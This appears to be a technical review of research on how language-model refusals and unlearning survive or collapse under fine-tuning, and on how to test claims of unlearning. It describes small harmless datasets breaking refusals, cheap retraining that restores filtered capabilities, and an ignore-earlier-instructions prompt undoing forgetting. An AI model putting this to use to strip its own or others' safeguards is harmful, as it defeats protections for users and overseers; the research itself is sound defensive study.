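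As a check, Lee and colleagues scaled up the trigger patterns of seven toxic vectors, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scaling up a pattern changes how strongly the vector fires when an input matches, but not which inputs match. The toxic text may have returned because the few remaining activations became much larger, not because the stream moved back to where it was. The nearly unchanged value vectors are better evidence that the model kept the capability.

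Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found a similar pattern for refusals. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines an operation with something to apply it to. Some combinations count as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe requests with a blank token. For an MLP layer, the result is

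W_after = W_before + ΔW

The added part, ΔW, responded to unsafe requests but barely to safe ones. It also wrote mostly in directions that the old weights barely used, so it added to the old computation rather than replacing it. Prompts that got around the safety training produced activations much like those of safe requests, and ΔW hardly responded to them. The model then carried out the unsafe request, which it could not have done if training had removed the ability.

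The researchers found similar groupings of safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But they compared pretrained versions of those models with finished chat versions, so ordinary chat training may account for part of the difference.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned larger chat models by removing weights involved in producing harmful answers, then fine-tuned both the pruned and the unpruned models on harmless data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers reached 0.300 without pruning and 0.036 with it. Harmless data is unlikely to teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the unpruned model had probably kept that ability through its safety training. The difference was smaller for Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 0.224 without pruning and 0.153 with it.

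### Safety in the first few words

An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training is often shallow in this sense, which concerns position in the answer rather than layers in the model. Fine-tuning could then undo it just by changing how answers begin.

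*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on harmful data lowered the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

The effect is shallower with some training methods than with others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Standard DPO therefore affects tokens well beyond the opening, but less strongly than training can.

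A model can also carry information about harm deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A linear classifier could detect harm from the model's internal state at those tokens, and did so more easily as the answer grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the words the model had written itself. Longer harmful text also contains more evidence of harm, so the improvement may not result from safety training.

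### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. At the last token of the user's request, the models' internal states group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to accept it. At the last of the few formatting tokens that follow, the states group by whether the model will refuse.

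Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these groups. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse. To separate their effects, they added a question to the request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

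The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, since "No" is a natural refusal word. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers said that the refusal direction mostly encodes the output of refusal words, and that it remains open whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

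When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result after harmless fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B's activations moved strongly towards compliance, but harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups.

However, this separation may have little to do with safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six chat models and applied them unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. But probes on three related base models without safety training scored between 0.907 and 0.944, and a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84. A model can evidently learn to distinguish the two kinds of request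 from pretraining alone, so finding that it still does so after fine-tuning does not show that a safeguard survived.

The same experiments also show how a signal can survive fine-tuning but stop working. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when the scores of harmful and harmless requests shift together. Fine-tuning shifted them this way, so when the researchers kept the probe's original cut-off between the two, its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests. If the model's refusal mechanism also responds only above a certain level, such a shift could stop it from responding without erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

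Other results suggest that fine-tuning does alter how models represent harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that directions related to harmfulness rotated by 54.4 degrees on average. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning substantially reduced the separation between harmless and malicious requests. One of its two measures counts refusals decoded from intermediate layers, so it partly reflects the refusal signal rather than recognition of harm. The other is a direct measure of geometric separation, and its decline conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results.

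### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data breaks refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They started with each model as released and with versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content or refusals. An AI judge decided whether the models' answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

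| Model | Unsafe answers before | After 100 harmless examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
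| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

A second harmless dataset gave similar results, with 64.5% to 79.6% of answers unsafe. In a version of Llama whose extra safety training used DPO, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 67.0%.

Guo and colleagues stress that safety collapsed while general ability declined only mildly. Their Qwen model gives much clearer evidence than the matching Llama model that refusals can fail while most other abilities survive. Qwen lost only 3 points on MMLU, yet 72.4% of its answers became unsafe. Llama gave more unsafe answers, at 85.7%, but it also lost 14 points on MMLU, about a third of its advantage over guessing.

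The size of the collapse also depends on the test. On the requests used for the table, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples ended up far less safe than Llama as released. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the harmless fine-tuning only cancelled the extra safety training. The model resisted 90.5% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 47.0% after it, compared with 44.8% for Llama as released.

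### The refusal–compliance margin

To see what happened inside this Llama model, Guo and colleagues extended the logit difference from two tokens to two groups of tokens. One group, R, contains words that open a refusal, and the other, C, contains words that open a compliant answer. For a harmful request x, the refusal–compliance margin at layer l is

m_l(x) = max_{t in R} z_l(x)_t − max_{t in C} z_l(x)_t

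Here z_l(x)_t is the logit of token t, computed by applying the logit lens to the residual stream after layer l, just before the model generates its first word. The margin is positive if the highest logit among the refusal words is greater than the highest among the compliance words.

In the safety-trained model, the refusal logit overtook the compliance logit in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and higher, so refusal never overtook it. This resembles the case in which an intact circuit is outweighed by a competing signal. It also fits *DataShield*'s finding that fine-tuning on harmless data mainly makes models more compliant.

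Like the logit difference, the margin can fall before behaviour changes. A researcher taught a toy transformer to refuse, then trained it on an unrelated task. The gap between refusal and compliance logits shrank steadily in all three runs, but the refusals stopped at very different times, after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps.

But a rising refusal logit does not prove that a safety mechanism survived. Some words that open refusals, such as "I", also open ordinary answers, so their logits might rise for any request. Taking the same measurement on harmless requests would show how much of the rise depends on the request being harmful. The margin also covers only the first word of the answer, and a model can open with an agreeable word and still refuse.

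### How sensitive refusals are to small changes

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility of refusals with a quantity called Fisher information. It measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights move slightly. For each part of the network, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal, which shows how each weight affects it, and averaged over N examples:

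F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive refusals are to movement in that direction. A small step of length α in that direction changes the refusal behaviour by approximately ½ λ α², so when λ is large, even a short step has a noticeable effect.

In the baseline model, this sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The most sensitive direction in each part accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity over the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in the matrix that writes the final MLP layer's output to the residual stream, while the middle layers became even less sensitive. In a comparison model trained on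 science questions, the same measure rose by a factor of only 1.2.

The researchers conclude that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the output, and that fine-tuning makes this pathway fragile. But refusals were least sensitive just before the harmless examples broke them, and according to the formula, this should have protected them from small changes. The increase in the final layer was measured after fine-tuning, so it may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

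The model's confidence also affects the measure. For a single token with probability p, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so F is roughly proportional to (1 − p)². If p falls from 0.99 to 0.97, F grows about ninefold even if nothing else changes. Part of the 11.2-fold increase could therefore reflect a less confident model. That would not explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

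### Does the fault lie in the final layer?

Guo and colleagues also copied the residual stream from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the first word appears. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The figure is almost no help in locating the fault, because only the last normalisation and the unembedding come between the final layer and the output. If fine-tuning had left these two steps unchanged, copying the final state would have restored exactly 100% of the margin, whichever layer contained the fault. The missing 3.1% mostly reflects how much fine-tuning changed these two steps.

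The researchers also copied the final state in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, to test whether the safety-trained model needs its own final state to refuse. This made the refusal margin negative. The result has the same limitation, because the inserted state already contains the fine-tuned model's preference for compliance.

The results from earlier layers are more informative about where the damage is. If fine-tuning had damaged only the final layer, restoring the state just before it would not help, because the damaged layer would still process that state. If it had damaged only an early layer, restoring the state right after that layer would repair everything. Guo and colleagues report that the effect of restoration grew with depth and was largest at the final layer, which suggests that fine-tuning changed several layers and that changes near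 the end contributed substantially.

This pattern may understate the role of the earlier layers. The researchers replaced the state at only one token position, so later attention heads could still attend to the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* avoids this problem by replacing the states at every position in the prompt and the answer. After harmful fine-tuning, inserting the original model's states from partway through the network was enough to bring back refusals. The layer at which recovery reached half its maximum ranged from about halfway through the network in Llama 3.1 8B to about four-fifths of the way through in Yi 1.5 9B. The original model's states on a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so the recovery did not come from merely disturbing the damaged model.

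In Llama, the upper half of the damaged network could therefore still turn a healthy state into a refusal. This is hard to reconcile with a fault mainly in the final layer, although the two studies used different training data and Guo and colleagues changed all the weights. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning may well damage different parts of the network.

### What brings refusals back

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had kept its internal representations of safety and lost only their connection to refusals.

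Such a quick recovery suggests that the safety training partly survived, but ten examples might also be enough to teach a model to refuse every request, which would prevent unsafe answers too. The researchers checked general ability with tests such as MMLU, which would not necessarily reveal that a model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The experiment lacked a control in which a chat model without safety training is given the same ten examples and tested on both harmful and harmless requests.

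Beginning each answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers, without any change to the weights. They fell from 85.7% to 34.8% in Llama with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in Llama with 10,000. An apology usually leads to a refusal in ordinary text, so the opening itself makes a refusal much more likely. But both models received the same opening, and the one with more safety training refused far more reliably, so some effect of the extra training had probably survived.

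### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

Fine-tuning can also make a model's advice dangerous without involving refusals. In August 2026, a researcher reported trying to repair models that others had trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on the same questions and searched 1,008 parts of the network for those whose original outputs made the answers safer. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 of 28. An AI judge then rated the answers to 36 new questions without knowing which method had produced each one.

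| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three examples of safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removing one direction from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads' outputs nearly restored the original behaviour. Accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 100%, so the patch had not visibly damaged other abilities. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B given the same kind of bad training, patching 14 parts raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

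However, as with other patches from an original model, the copied outputs may supply part of the answer. The prompt with three examples is better evidence of what the fine-tuned model kept. The examples did not answer the new questions, so the model must have used medical knowledge still in its weights to give 23 safe answers. With only 36 questions, the difference between 23 and 27 safe answers could be chance. The difference between nine unsafe answers and one is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that a prompt leaves some of the bad behaviour in place.

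The training had changed weights in the MLP layers, but the search selected only attention heads. These heads probably produced bad advice because their input had changed, not because training had altered them. The best place to repair a behaviour may therefore differ from the place that training changed. The researcher also added a direction associated with the bad behaviour to the original model. This produced two unsafe answers out of 15, compared with one for a random direction of the same size, so the direction did not reproduce the failure. These experiments used only one run per model. The small LoRA updates also left the original weights in place underneath, which probably made the repair easier.

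### Gradient conflict and real forgetting

An older explanation for fragile refusals is gradient conflict, in which the new task pushes the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely. For one small training step of size η, the refusal error changes by approximately

−η g_safe · g_new + ½ η² g_newᵀ H g_new

The gradients g_safe and g_new measure how the error on refusals and the error on the new task change with the weights, and H describes the curvature of the refusal error. The first term increases the refusal error when the gradients point in opposing directions. The second term can increase it even when the gradients are at right angles, and Guo and colleagues' sensitivity explanation concerns this term.

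To test the older explanation, Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to choose the 100 harmless examples with the least conflict. In Llama with 256 extra safety examples, the first method's examples led to 54.2% unsafe answers and the second's to 61.8%, compared with 83.0% for randomly chosen examples. In Llama with 10,000 safety examples, however, the second method's examples led to more unsafe answers than random ones, 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

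The researchers conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it. But even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may conflict with safety, so the experiment does not show what happens without any conflict. *DataShield* also reports that removing the examples that shift a model most towards compliance helps to preserve its safety, even when none of the data looks harmful.

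Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, argue that mathematical reasoning and safety partly rely on the same neurons, so training on one can damage the other. When they switched off neurons associated with refusals in several models, the share of harmful answers rose by 13.3 percentage points and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the share of harmful answers by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3 points.

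Training on mathematics that required reasoning raised harmful answers by 5.3 points, while training on similar text that only required copying had almost no effect. This is evidence against the idea that any change to the weights breaks refusals. Yan and colleagues also developed a measure of how much safety-related activity shrinks as mathematical activity grows. Across four models, its correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.06 for the same measure on random neurons. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.89, and each was based on only a few checkpoints of a training run. They are consistent with reasoning overwriting part of the safety mechanism, but the neurons may still work and merely receive different input.

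General forgetting also plays a part in heavy fine-tuning. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama models scored between 28% and 31% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so their loss of refusals is weak evidence of an effect specific to safety. After LoRA training on the same examples, however, Llama with 256 extra safety examples gave 58.8% unsafe answers, while its MMLU score fell only from 66.5% to 64.5%. General forgetting cannot explain such a selective loss, although the model may still have forgotten part of what safety training taught it.

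## How should a claim of unlearning or safe fine-tuning be tested?

A developer who says that a model has unlearned a dangerous subject may mean that the model no longer discusses it in normal use, that restoring the knowledge would take a lot of effort, or that the knowledge is no longer in the model. A claim that fine-tuning has made a model safe is ambiguous in the same way, and each meaning needs different evidence.

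| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour does not appear in normal use | Varied prompts, formats and languages, tried on the version people will run, including any quantised version | Probes and patches, which can find knowledge the model never uses |
| The behaviour is costly to restore | A serious search for the cheapest successful retraining, compared with a control that never had the capability | Output tests, probes, or one retraining attempt that fails |
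| The knowledge or mechanism is absent | Agreement with a retain model on several kinds of test, including retraining and patching | Matching outputs, or any single failure to recover the knowledge |

A model can behave as if it never learned a capability while its weights still retain some of it, so even a perfect match in outputs does not show that the capability has been removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a retain model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the retain model's output probabilities in both languages until the two almost matched. When they retrained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly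 as the retain model. They found the same pattern in models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

### Behaviour in normal use

A narrow set of questions can miss knowledge that a different wording brings out, so researchers should vary the prompts. They should also test the version of the model that people will use. If users will run a four-bit version, tests at full precision are not enough. If the model can search the web, the tests should include retrieved text, because a model can pass on information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed most material about biological threats from the data they used to train models. The models still answered questions on the subject well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

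Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. In the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they hid the options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately.

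The right target score for an unlearned model is sometimes above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that even the retain model for TOFU correctly answers many questions about invented authors it was never trained on, perhaps because they resemble the authors it was trained on. An unlearned model that scores below the retain model may still encode the answers and be suppressing them.

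### The cost of restoring a capability

To measure how much retraining it takes to restore a capability, researchers have to try to restore it. Lee, Foote and colleagues retrained their models at several learning rates and reported the most successful attempt for each number of training steps. Testing only one learning rate could make a safeguard look strong just because that rate suited the model badly.

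Deeb and Roger point out that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower. With such a method, slow recovery of a capability could be evidence that relearning is harder, but it would not show that the method removed anything.

Comparing how quickly a treated model and a never-trained control learn the task helps, but it can mislead. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a small language model, a classification task and then removed the ability. The model needed 252 updates on average to relearn the task, while a version never trained on it needed 75. The researchers then rewrote the weights of one treated model in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its outputs unchanged. That model relearned the task in 25 updates instead of 280, so the original delay came largely from how the weights represented the function. The control was also worse at other tasks, so the comparison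 was not perfectly matched.

A claim about how hard it is to restore a capability should state which weights the testers could change, how they trained them and how hard they searched for a faster method. It should also cover retraining on harmless data, because users may undo a safeguard this way without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly weakened a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's hidden states when it processes harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in models trained on filtered data.

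### Absence of the knowledge

Retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, as it did in Deeb and Roger's experiments, but a failed attempt cannot prove that the knowledge is absent.

Membership inference, a privacy test, estimates from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Deeb and Roger note that it does not measure whether the model knows a fact, which the model could also have learned from another text.

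*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argue that a change in outputs alone does not establish that a capability has been removed. To support a claim that it is absent, researchers therefore need to compare the model's internal states with those of a retain model.

### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a score for this comparison that uses a retain model, the unlearned model and the full model, which is the original before unlearning.

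All three models receive the same question and its correct answer as input, so differences in what they would write do not affect the comparison. The researchers measure how strongly each model predicts each token in the words that carry the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in an answer about an author's birthplace. They exclude the standard phrases around those words because a model can predict them without any information about the author.

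In stage 1, the researchers copy the retain model's residual stream into the full model, one layer at a time, at the positions that predict the fact. For each layer l, they measure D_l, the drop in the average log-probability of the fact's tokens. A large D_l means the full model's state at that layer contained knowledge that the retain model's state lacks. They ignore layers where D_l is 0.05 or less.

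In stage 2, they repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's states and obtain a second drop, U_l. If the unlearned model still encodes the fact, its states should do little damage to the full model's prediction. If unlearning has removed the fact, they should do about as much damage as the retain model's states. The score is

r_l = U_l / D_l, limited to the range from 0 to 1

UDS = Σ_l D_l r_l / Σ_l D_l

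A score of 0 means that the full model can still read the fact from the unlearned model's states, and a score of 1 means that it can read the fact no better from those states than from the retain model's. An invented two-layer example shows the calculation.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop with the retain model's state | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop with the unlearned model's state | 0.5 | 0.9 |
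| Share erased | 0.25 | 0.90 |

UDS = (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.90) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.47

Layer A counts twice as much as layer B because its baseline drop is twice as large. Looking only at layer B would suggest that unlearning had removed nearly everything.

As a check, Lee, Kim and Jo applied the score to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had trained on only half of the forget set. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.50. An average near 0.5 can therefore mean either that half the facts are missing or that every fact is partly erased, and the scores for individual questions show which is the case.

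### How the score compares with other measures

Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 measures of unlearning on TOFU, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. To test faithfulness, they checked how well each measure separated 30 models that had trained on the forget set from 30 that had not. To test robustness, they took 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with different settings, and checked how each measure changed after four-bit quantisation and after one pass of retraining on the forget set. The table shows five of the measures.

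| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens, compared with the retain model | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Probability of right answers relative to wrong ones | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| Overlap with the correct wording | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.456 |
| Similarity of hidden states to the retain model's | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

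The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, so it is low if either part is low. Plain similarity of hidden states scored poorly on both parts. Unlearning can rearrange these states without removing a fact, and brief retraining can rearrange them again.

The relearning part of robustness compares how much a measure changes in the unlearned and retain models:

R = 1 − |Δ_unlearned − Δ_retain| / (|Δ_unlearned| + |Δ_retain|)

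If a measure fails to detect hidden knowledge, retraining may restore that knowledge and change the measure's score much more in the unlearned model than in the retain model. This lowers R, as it should. However, the researchers tested each measure only on models it had classified as unlearned, so the 20 measures were not all tested on the same models.

UDS is a poor substitute for repeated tests after quantisation and retraining when the claim is about how hard it is to restore a behaviour. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that developers could use it this way because the score is so stable. But they explain that stability by saying that one pass of retraining quickly restores a model's answers without greatly changing the deeper knowledge that UDS measures. The behaviour can therefore return even when the score is stable.

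### Results by method

The next table gives each method's score at the settings that did best on the usual measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability. The last column shows how closely the method's membership inference results match the retain model's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | What training encourages | UDS | Membership match |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitating the model's own outputs with the right token's logit lowered | 0.871 | 0.091 |
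| AltPO | Preferring a plausible alternative answer | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Lowering the answer's probability, without a reference model | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | Preferring "I don't know" to the right answer | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | Producing meaningless hidden states | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | Lowering the answer's probability relative to a reference model | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | Increasing error on the forget set while preserving other text | 0.515 | 0.789 |
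| IdkNLL | Imitating "I don't know" answers | 0.251 | 0.000 |

A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from those that had not. By that standard, only UNDIAL and AltPO erased the facts, and UNDIAL's outputs still differed greatly from the retain model's in the membership tests.

A model can also score high without having erased the fact. AltPO teaches the model a different answer, so its hidden states may make that answer more likely. Copying them into the full model would then lower the probability of the original fact even if the unlearned model still stored it elsewhere. RMU's scrambled states could inflate the score in the same way. Because the score is capped at 1, it also cannot distinguish a model that matches the retain model from one that is more severely disrupted.

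### Two cases of hidden knowledge

Lee, Kim and Jo examined one IdkDPO model on a question whose answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and showed no trace of the answer in several middle layers, but UDS gave a score of only 0.209. The logit lens can miss information whose encoding has changed. UDS first runs the state through the full model's remaining layers, which could still recover the answer.

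Both methods showed that only about a quarter of the knowledge was gone at the final layer. The average log-probability had dropped by 0.436, so each token was still, on average, about 65% as likely as before. The full model adds almost no processing after that layer, so the answer was probably still present near the unlearned model's output. Someone could have found this without patching by supplying the start of the correct answer and checking the probability of the next words.

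The other case is a model trained with IdkNLL to answer "I don't know". It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but between 0.025 and 0.049 on questions about names, books and other details. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that the change is deeper for yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" works as a negation of the answer. A simpler explanation is the position of the answer. "Yes" is the first word of the response, where the model was trained to begin "I don't know". For the other questions, the test supplies an opening phrase before the fact, so it skips the point where the refusal would start.

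### What the score leaves open

UDS needs a retain model, which rarely exists for knowledge from pretraining. Lee, Kim and Jo found that stage 2 alone ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A developer can therefore compare unlearning methods without a retain model, but cannot tell whether the best of them has reached the level of a model that never learned the facts.

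The main evaluation also used a small model and fictional facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so the cut-off of 0.77 may not apply to pretrained knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which would allow a more realistic test.

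Even a low score does not prove that the unlearned model can use the knowledge it encodes, because the full model reads out that knowledge and the unlearned model may have lost the machinery to do so. Retraining on unrelated facts would help show whether the unlearned model can recover that ability without outside help.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues used their finding about imitation to make unlearning more durable. They suppressed the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the resulting model. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that remains in the old weights but no longer affects those outputs. It relearned the capability much more slowly than a model that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as one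 trained on filtered data.

The success of distillation depends on the quality of the unlearning step before it. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 62% on the others, while a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden answers left it with 1.3% and 80%. Distillation worked less well after RMU.

Starting again from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before distillation:

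new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

α controls how much of the old model to discard, and β controls the strength of the noise. Larger values of α generally made relearning harder but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

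The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On WMDP, the method made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

*DUET* (2026) distills a model that withholds knowledge because of a special prompt. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions undid the forgetting in the prompted model but not in the distilled one. This supports a claim about behaviour under hostile prompts but does not show what retraining would recover.

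### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent their models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They searched the training data for terms typical of the subject, and their strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens about the subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

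Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios measure how little the filtered models had learned, not how much training it would take to teach them afterwards. In a separate retraining test, token filtering was about ten times as resistant as an advanced unlearning method.

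Retraining can still cost little in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already has suitable data and the necessary skills could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter with about $50 of computing time. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins and cost more to restore, but restoring even a 3-billion-parameter model cost no more than about $80.

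In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by using some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

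| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Retraining took about 20 times as long after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, but the 2.09 million tokens it needed are still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. These figures are much lower than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, partly because the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style, without learning enough facts to answer questions.

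Rosati and colleagues challenge the idea that filtering itself makes recovery slow. They rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model in an equivalent form, then trained it on questions about biological threats. After 293 updates, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model in its original form. A different rewrite of the weights made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering after accounting for the form of the weights.

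The results on new questions support a more limited conclusion. The filtered model scored 45.3% in its original form and 54.0% after rewriting, which closed about three-fifths of the gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The comparison also gave the filtered model a favourable form but left the unfiltered one as released. It used a short run of plain gradient descent, so a longer attack or another training algorithm could give a different result.

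Filtering the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks a capability either, because the model can acquire it from related data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of some viruses from its training data. Linear probes on its hidden states predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without such filtering.

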